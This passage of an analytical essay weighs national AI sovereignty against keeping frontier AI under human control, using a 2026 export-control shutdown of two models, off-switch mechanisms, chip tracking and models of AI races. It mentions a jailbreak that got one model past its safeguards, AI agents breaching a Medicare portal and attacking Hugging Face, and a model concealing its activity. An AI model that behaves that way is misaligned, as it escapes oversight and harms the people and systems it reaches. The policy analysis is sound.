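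### Putting dependence first

Many governments may understand all of this and still care more about dependence. The workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue AI agents "have not been central" to sovereignty debates in many middle powers and emerging economies. Governments there often see such dangers as remote, or as less pressing than market concentration, subordination to a superpower and losing access. Poorer countries more easily recognise the economic risks of AI, such as the displacement of informal workers.

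A workshop summary is fairly weak evidence for a claim about so many countries. The participants were experts from civil society, industry and academia, but the memo doesn't name them. It reports no vote or survey, so readers can't tell whether a given sentence reflects a consensus or one participant's view. The memo also draws on the two institutions' continuing research, which may be a better basis, but it doesn't identify which claims come from that research and which from the workshop. It was also written to inform American strategy for spreading AI abroad, which could lead people to see other countries' policies mainly as reactions to the United States.

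Other sources support half of the finding, that dependence drives the debate. Tanner and colleagues link the interest in sovereignty to growing dependence on a few firms and jurisdictions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, writes that many countries are hedging against the chance that the US government will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. William Fry, an Irish law firm, discusses a US Department of Commerce order of 12 June 2026 under the heading "The dependency made visible". These sources are less helpful on whether governments neglect catastrophic risk, since a country could worry about both. The absence of model behaviour from the two European lists is more direct evidence of neglect, though the lists come from one wealthy region that regulates AI safety through other laws.

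It may well be reasonable for a single country to put reducing dependence first. A government that pays to make its hospitals less dependent on one supplier gets the full benefit. If it pays for research on controlling frontier models, the benefit is spread across the whole world, and without a frontier developer it may have no way to get the results adopted. But every other government can reason the same way, and if they all do, too little effort goes into addressing a danger that threatens everybody.

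The ranking is harder to defend if it depends on loss of control being remote. The workshop took place two days before an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal and less than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The memo predicts that priorities will shift if powerful models start to cause serious harm across borders. The response to the Medicare breach was an early test of that prediction, with rather mixed results. There was political support in Australia for both domestic AI and safety regulation, at least once an agent had caused trouble there.

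Countries with different priorities can also make a deal. In one arrangement the memo discusses, the United States guarantees access to frontier AI, and its partners make safety and security commitments in return. A government that cares little about rogue agents might still accept safety rules to keep that access. But many governments do not see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and the idea looks most workable for countries with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. A country with nothing comparable might have to make the commitments without a guarantee it could rely on.

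### Whose control is human control?

A defender of sovereignty can challenge the impression so far that the two kinds of control are separate goods that a government can rank. Particular people, not humanity as a whole, switch off computers, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026, and those people work for a company or a state.

According to this argument, people can control a frontier model only if they have access to it, and nearly everyone with that access answers to Washington or Beijing. People in Kenya or Portugal don't have it, and no world body has the power to give it to them. Their own state is the only institution they can hope to influence that might also obtain access for them. National control is therefore the only human control that most peoples can have, and telling them to put human control first amounts to asking them to trust the Americans or the Chinese.

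Some definitions of loss of control strengthen the complaint, because under them AI remains under control as long as one American company can still stop its model, even if the rest of the world cannot intervene. Tran adds that large technology firms supply many of the critical resources for AI, though they ordinarily have no democratic authority to govern.

This seems right as an argument about who should decide. "Keep humans in control" is incomplete until someone says which humans, and if Washington and Beijing designed a safety regime alone, they would owe everyone else a justification. People who worry about loss of control also have a practical reason to accept the argument, because governments are unlikely to support rules that exclude them.

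The word "only" is too strong, however, because Australia does not need an Australian model to impose its planned rules on foreign developers. A defender of sovereignty could fairly answer that this is still national control, since a state would be governing AI under its own law. But the value of such rules comes from helping people see what the system does.

If humanity is too abstract to hold a switch, so is a nation such as France. A few engineers at a French company or ministry would hold it, and whether French voters had any say would depend on parliament, the courts and inspectors. Research on the meaning of "sovereignty" shows that the word can leave unclear who has control. Tran cites Hummel and colleagues' review of 341 publications on data sovereignty, which found that meaningful control was a central idea but that writers disagreed about who should have it, over what, and for the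 sake of which values. Tran also draws on work by Roberts to argue that a government's formal authority does not by itself justify a particular use of AI, and that nobody can take meaningful public participation for granted.

Most importantly, the argument assumes that there is control to share out. Whenever control exists, somebody in particular exercises it, but in a loss of control nobody does, and no rival state holds the missing control and could hand it back. A sovereign agent on a blockchain is the clearest example, but an ordinary model that conceals what it is doing would raise the same problem. Giving a ministry authority over that model would settle who is entitled to correct it, but the ministry would still need a way to find out what was wrong and a correction that worked.

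Armies learned from machines much simpler than AI that undisputed national authority over a weapon does not make it reliable. According to CNAS, a software error in the timing system of an American Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud in 1991, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. The United States had built the system and its own forces operated it, so no foreign supplier could block a fix. Failures of this kind led to decades of investment in testing.

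## Who should hold the off switch?

The army that owned the Patriot batteries could at least switch them off. Most countries cannot switch off the frontier models they use, because the companies that run those models are American and answer to the US government. In June 2026, that government used its power over one of these companies.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, especially for help with hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

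Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for every customer, including Americans.

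The government cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could say only that it understood the jailbreak to be the reason. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the letter's legal basis looked odd. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the ban also applied to Canadians and Danes.

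Anthropic complied but objected. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

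The two sides settled in stages. On 26 June Commerce let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

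*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions of the decision. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Mythos came back much more slowly for foreigners. Australian security agencies had received a preview about two weeks before the ban, but in early July they could use Fable and not Mythos, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 only in September and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos,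 but one of Bloomberg's sources said it did not get version 5.1 either. It is unclear whether Washington or Anthropic made that choice.

### An ally cut off, or an unsafe model stopped?

European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said it proved the need for sovereignty, a reaction the Stanford and Carnegie memo also reports from abroad. They had good evidence, since allied security agencies had lost a tool overnight because of a private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal authority was also doubtful, because the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and someone who sends Fable a question never receives the model itself. A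 company filed a lawsuit on 23 June, but a hospital that has lost its software needs it back before a court can rule.

The way access came back is stronger evidence of dependence than the shutdown. Americans lost the models along with everyone else on 12 June, but on 26 June the government chose American institutions to regain access to Mythos.

Still, the cut-off was fairly mild, because Anthropic's other models kept working and most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which is older and somewhat weaker. The US government has shown that it will withhold its best AI from allies for a few weeks or months, which is much less severe than cutting off everything they use.

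People who worry about human control could be somewhat relieved by the same events. A government had doubts about a powerful model three days after its release, and by midnight no customer could use it. The model returned with a stronger filter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the episode as the first time a government's intervention led a developer to suspend general access to a model. Anyone who thinks states should be able to stop dangerous AI has to want some version of this power to exist.

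As a safety measure, though, the order was poorly targeted. Officials described the danger as misuse by people, and a ban on foreign users is at least relevant to that. But the ban would have done little about a model that was itself out of control, because Anthropic's American staff could legally keep running it inside the company. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI. Rozenshtein adds that controls covering foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

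The order may also have removed little risk. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic offered this evidence in its own defence, although it says it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the new filter recognises one known technique but leaves the underlying ability in the model.

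Some observers suspect that the real motive was political, according to NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and weapons, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June order. But a grudge against Anthropic doesn't explain why the government also asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6.

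Both readings are correct, and they describe the same power. A law that barred Washington from ever cutting off foreign users would also remove one of the few tools any government has used to stop a frontier model. The episode is better evidence about dependence than about safety, because it showed that officials could act fast but left open whether they had picked the right model for the right reason.

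### What each switch stops

"Off switch" covers several different acts, and the Fable order involved only some of them.

To cut off a customer's access to a hosted model, the provider cancels the key that identifies the customer in each request, and its servers then refuse those requests. Customers may be surprised by what stops working, because office software can call a model without anyone logging in to it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

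To halt a running system, the operator has to end the programs, cancel the passwords and keys they hold, and find every copy, including any on other people's machines. OpenAI spent more than a week doing this in July 2026.

Withdrawing a model everywhere means the developer stops serving it, gets its cloud partners to do the same, and stops using it internally. Anthropic withdrew Fable from customers but kept the weights, which is why it could restore the service within a day.

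Restricting chips works more slowly. Refusing to sell them does not stop the chips already delivered, but over several years it limits how many copies of a model a country can run and how large a model it can train.

| Switch | Who holds it when a foreign company hosts the model | Who holds it when the country runs the model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Access cut-off | The provider and its government | The domestic operator and its government |
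| Halting a running system | The provider's engineers | The domestic operator's engineers, for their own copies only |
| Withdrawing a model everywhere | The developer, if it controls every copy | The developer, if the weights are closed and every operator cooperates; nobody, if they are open |
| Restricting chips | The states that supply chips and the machines to make them | The same states |

If a country runs a model at home, nobody abroad can cut off its access to that model, but foreign restrictions on chips still apply. A ministry with its own copy would also have to install each fix and watch for misuse itself. By contrast, Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every Fable user at once, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

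### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer, who has no list of the copies and no way to disable them. The developer can take down the download page and change the licence for later versions. Most large companies would probably respect a request to stop using a dangerous model, but someone with a copy on a private server can ignore the request or pass the files on.

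The safeguards are also easy to avoid. A classifier such as Fable's is a separate program on the provider's servers, and a person who downloads an open model need not run one. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can often undo that training. The remaining option is to control hardware. Cloud companies could refuse to host the largest open models, which need several expensive data-centre chips, but smaller versions can run on a good desktop computer.

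This matters because open models are close to the frontier. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 in late September 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its new MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models in its comparison, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). That gap of about 12 points doesn't convert neatly into time, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed by about three months on average. More recently, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an interview reproduced in IELP Blog's *Competing Views of Sovereignty* that China, whose developers publish many of the strongest open models, was "a few months" behind the United States.

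If those estimates are roughly right, withdrawing a closed model leaves a few months before anyone can download something comparable. That delay can help, but only if somebody uses it. Project Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders with early access can repair software before attackers get equally strong tools. By Anthropic's account, though, there was no delay for the ability in the Amazon report, because much weaker models already had it.

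### Switches in the chips

Chips are much easier to control than files. Export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, because inspectors can follow physical goods by serial number. Just Security notes that Commerce was using the same kind of private letter to restrict chip sales to China long before the Fable order. Smugglers get round such restrictions by shipping chips through third countries, and some American legislators want the chips to reveal their location.

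The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips sold abroad and make sellers report signs of diversion. It also calls for a study of further security mechanisms. One way to check location is to time a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip answers with a secret key that proves its identity. If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the distance $d$ between them can be no more than

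$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it. Timing the replies to several servers can show roughly which country the chip is in. Legislators have also tried to restrict remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, as Rozenshtein explains, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

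The secure hardware used to locate a chip could also support a remote off switch, which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes most strongly. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that any built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Nvidia could also lose sales if buyers stopped trusting its products, but the security argument is still sound. Nvidia has been more flexible about location tracking, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built tracking software that customers could choose to install.

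Governments that buy chips see an off switch as a threat to their independence. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, though the company denied there were any. An American ally could object just as reasonably. It might build its own data centre after the Fable episode to escape decisions made in Washington, then find that Washington could disable the processors.

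Advocates of international limits on AI need to verify how chips are used as well as where they are. A location check could show that a chip is in Dubai and not in Shenzhen, but not whether it was scheduling hospital appointments or training a dangerous model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. To enforce the cap, states would move clusters above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the hardware was doing.

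A disabling switch that only the United States held would be a poor basis for such an agreement, because China would have a strong reason to buy or build chips without one, and those chips would be outside the system. The limits require inspection that each side can trust, which is harder to get than a clause in an export licence.

### Does a sovereign model only move the switch?

Defenders of sovereignty can reply that somebody always holds the switch, so a country that runs its own model just moves the switch from San Francisco to its own capital. This is true if the new holder is able and willing to use it.

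Suppose a health ministry licenses a closed model from a foreign company and runs it on its own servers. The ministry has the legal power to stop the model, employs engineers who watch it at night, and rehearses shutting it down. The ministry now holds the off switch, which is arguably better, since it will notice harm to its own patients sooner than a company abroad would. Without the engineers, nobody at the ministry would know when to stop the model, and the foreign provider could no longer stop or repair it, so the country would be left without a working off switch.

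Publishing a model's weights removes any global off switch. A government that pays for a powerful new model and then publishes its weights therefore removes the switch for other countries as well as its own. A ministry that adopts a model already on the internet doesn't change this, because the publisher removed the switch at release.

Portugal would lose little protection by giving up the foreign switch. The Commerce Department acted against Fable because of American national security, and it seems unlikely to cut off a model for giving bad advice to patients in Portugal. Losing the developer's filters, monitoring and repairs would be more serious, because they run every day and a small agency would struggle to match them.

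People's willingness to use an off switch depends partly on what happens afterwards. Anthropic's customers lost Fable but kept Opus 4.8, which made the shutdown bearable. If a country's hospitals, courts and tax office all ran on a single national model, switching it off would halt their work, and ministers would look for reasons to wait. A government that keeps a second model ready can switch off the first on a suspicion. Planners who care about sovereignty already want spare suppliers in case a foreign company withdraws, and the same spending would make human control more credible.

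### Sharing the switch

After the Fable order, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a part in the decision. He wanted trusted partners to apply similar standards to such technologies "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. If several states shared an off switch, they would have to decide how many must agree before anyone uses it.

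Suppose that five states share one. Each would vote for a stop 60% of the time when a stop is needed, and 5% of the time when it isn't. If they vote independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least $k$ of the five vote to stop is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{5-i}$$

| Votes required | Chance of a stop when one is needed | Chance of a stop when none is needed |
|---|---|---|
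| Any one state | 99% | 23% |
| Three of five | 68% | 0.1% |
| All five | 8% | Almost zero |

The percentages are invented, and real allies would not vote independently, since they share intelligence and influence one another. But the trade-off is real. Requiring unanimity protects everybody from a wrongful cut-off but makes the switch nearly useless in an emergency. If any one state can act alone, the switch is much more useful in an emergency, but everybody is more exposed to a wrongful cut-off.

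One solution is to have different rules for stopping a model and for excluding a customer. Any member could order a brief halt that applied to every member, and it would lapse unless a majority confirmed it. Cutting off one member while the others kept access would need almost everyone's consent. Under these rules, American officials could still have stopped Fable and Mythos on 12 June, but they could not have given Mythos back to American companies first.

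Hardware could help to enforce this. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, examines chips that need a signed licence to keep working at full capacity. If several states had to sign each renewal, no single state could keep a system running against the wishes of the rest. Those states would then depend on one another to keep their own chips running, and many of them object to that kind of dependence in Nvidia's chips.

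The larger obstacle is that the United States would have to give up a power it now holds alone, and its officials seem pleased to have it. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". ENISA needed more than three months of negotiation just to test one model. The proposal for an allied frontier laboratory would avoid part of this problem, because its members could write the rules before they had a model to fight over.

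Other states have more leverage over chips. The factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make the most advanced ones depend on Dutch machines that no other country can yet match. Each of these states can already hold up new supply, but none can stop a chip that has been delivered. Narayan admitted that Britain is "not in a terrific position" and said it needs more to bargain with to secure access to what others make. A country with such leverage could also ask for a vote on when to stop.

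## Does another national developer make loss of control more likely?

A country that doubts the US government will ever give it a vote on stopping a model can try to build a developer of its own. People who worry about loss of control may object that a third power racing towards superintelligence would add to the danger already posed by two. The strength of this objection depends on what the country plans to build, and most sovereign AI projects are not trying to build superintelligence.

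### What a sovereign project can affect

Many projects build or adapt a modest model for a local purpose, as Singapore did for Southeast Asian languages. These projects do not advance the world's most capable models, and they are unlikely to lead American developers to skip safety tests. Their risks are local, such as an agency running the model with weak safeguards and no monitoring.

Followers train their own large models but stay some months behind the leaders. They can spread abilities that only a few companies had before, especially if they publish the weights. A frontier project, such as the proposed allied laboratory, would try to match or beat the leaders, and the race argument applies mainly to such projects.

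In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose a measure that helps distinguish these projects. They compare generations of AI models to generations of fighter aircraft. An air force that buys all its jets abroad may be strong, but it depends on its suppliers. For each generation, they would count how many of the frontier models available to a country are its own. A country with only a local-language model would score zero. A follower might score above zero for past generations, but only a frontier project would do so for the current one. They have not yet calculated any scores.

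They also expect that an arms race may start once governments judge their AI power against an adversary's. A Canadian laboratory would presumably alarm the US government less than a Russian one with the same computers.

A government that buys thousands of advanced chips to serve its hospitals could later use many of them to train a frontier model, so a data centre's original purpose is only a rough guide to the risk.

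### How a race wears down safety

The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

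A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all of them have settled on the same *s*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the trim makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

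$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the result is above 1, teams choose total safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness.

The table's values come from the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. A team can gain a lot by cutting corners when *μ* = 1, while skill matters far more when *μ* = 6.

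| What each team knows | Risk at *μ* = 1, two teams | Five teams | Risk at *μ* = 6, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When a team gains a lot by cutting corners on safety, adding teams increases the danger regardless of what the teams know. When skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

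The case where every team knows the others' capability is probably closest to today's industry, because developers publish benchmark scores, though they can keep their newest models secret. In this case, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, for a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is just careless enough to make overtaking not worthwhile.

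With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead keeps its safety at 0.8. A new team that enters 0.1 behind the leader lowers the leader's safety to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. A new team that enters in third place changes neither the leader's safety nor the risk. So even the classic argument against adding competitors doesn't apply to a country that enters the race and stays well behind.

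The risk in the model is also lowest when nobody knows anything, which suggests that information is dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information has two opposing effects, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because rivals would be less likely to misjudge each other. But she is mainly concerned with war, and openness could make war less likely while still pushing two closely matched developers to skip tests. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that companies are already cutting corners under competitive pressure.

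### What newer models say about numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up. But each laboratory goes faster than the group would choose, because a head start mainly benefits the laboratory that has it, while a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

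The model measures this with a hurdle, which is how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. For *N* laboratories the hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

*r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. If a common rule bound everyone, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25% a month in Gan's example. Three competing laboratories each face a hurdle of 8.3%, so they reject many delays that would benefit all of them.

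In this example the chance of a catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan fits the model to the 75%, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the change is more informative than the figures themselves. In this version the total danger at any given speed stays the same however many laboratories there are, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. The increase stops at four laboratories because they can't go any faster. In another version, each new laboratory brings its own danger and can make the others slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

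*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a firm that quit would give up its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe.

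These results are a good reason to be cautious about a new frontier developer. They are much weaker evidence about a typical national champion, because each new laboratory in Gan's model starts with as much computing power and as good technology as the others.

### When would a state choose to pause?

Governments may care about more than profit, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on four quantities:

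- *Δ*, the leader's advantage in capability
- *W*, how much more a state gets from winning than from losing safely, from 0 to 1
- *C*, the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1
- *σ*, the uncertainty about whether the technology will work and who will get there

Roussel and colleagues set the risk of a state losing control of its own system at zero if it pauses, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 15% if it races and wins. They base the 15% on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. But these surveys cover AI in general and don't measure how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, so the 15% is best treated as an assumption.

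Take two equally capable states (*Δ* = 0) in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1). If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82%. The appendix contains formulas for two thresholds. Above *C*₁ a state pauses if its rival does, and above *C*₂ it pauses even if its rival races. With *P* = 0.5 as the chance of winning on equal terms, *s* = 0.85 as the chance that a racer's win is safe, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* = 1.5, they are

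$$C_1 = \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)(1-P) - 1 \approx 1.59$$

$$C_2 = \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)(1-P) - 1 \approx 8.86$$

The letter *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If losing control costs less than 1.59 times the value of a safe win, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.86 both pause, in what they call Safe Harmony. In between is Trust, where each state wants to do whatever the other does. At a cost of 3, for example, a state gets these payoffs:

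| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| **State races** | 0.327 | −0.025 |

Both states do best if they pause together. But a state that pauses alone does worst, so it pauses only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause.

Their fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. With a lead of *Δ* = 0.2 and the same cost of 3, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This pattern holds for any cost between about 1.35 and 3.56. The state to worry about is therefore one close behind the leader, because if the lead grows to *Δ* = 1, the laggard still races at a cost of 3 but has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning.

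The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. More importantly for this question, the model has only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses a two-player model, though it acknowledges that smaller states may join the race. Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong and colleagues, expect more players to make a pause harder, but they haven't modelled this.

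A rough calculation shows why they may be right. Suppose a state thinks each rival has a 60% chance of pausing. With one rival, that is above the 48% it needs. With two rivals who decide independently, the chance that both pause is only 36%. If the payoffs stayed about the same, a third frontier power could break up a pause that two powers would have kept, even if all three preferred it.

### Why racing may defeat itself

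In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, while accepting for the sake of argument two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

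A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project's data centres before the project is finished. The leading state could avoid this only if rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if rivals thought they could still win. But the argument assumes that states are well informed, so rivals would understand the stakes. A project that large would be hard to hide, and if the race is close enough for rivals to think they could win, the leader might lose.

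If the project survives, its owner must control a hastily built system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid jump in capability needed for a decisive advantage would also make control especially difficult, though they give no probability of failure.

Even an obedient system would give the few people who direct it enormous power, probably too much for a democracy to restrain. Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to race.

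If superintelligence would bring military dominance, a middle power's new national project at the frontier could become a target for sabotage or attack. If it wouldn't, a middle power has much less security reason to develop it first. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. That should reassure Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons but no frontier developer.

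Verification is the weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman think states could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's economic and military secrets. If they are right, every additional national developer makes restraint harder to check, because another government has to agree and its data centres have to be inspected.

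### Good intentions do not remove the problem

Extra developers can add danger even if they aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether some action would help. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens.

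Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is one such action. Suppose *N* laboratories could each publish weights that would do more harm than good. If each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly thinking that publication is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

In one example from the paper, the true value of acting is −1, and each laboratory's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory would then act wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 29% with two laboratories and about 50% with four. One mistake is enough, because nobody can recall the weights. A government whose laboratory can train such a model adds to *N*, even if the laboratory is publicly owned and everyone there means well.

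Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position avoid acting on their own judgement alone. They could talk first, defer to the group, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. The same problem arises when any one member can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation, such as a pause by all frontier developers.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That seems a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is less persuasive for actions that nobody can undo. One of the paper's own examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

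### Two developers or six

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2% chance every year of an uncontained failure, in which a system escapes the developer's control and the developer cannot stop it quickly. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 4% with two developers and 11% with six. Over ten years, it is about 33% with two and 70% with six.

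Nobody knows the real rate, and the failures would not be independent. The table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Two developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 4% | 11% |
| A shared flaw has a 1% chance of affecting all of them, and each has a separate 1% risk | 3% | 7% |
| One has a 10% risk and the others 2% | 12% | 19% |
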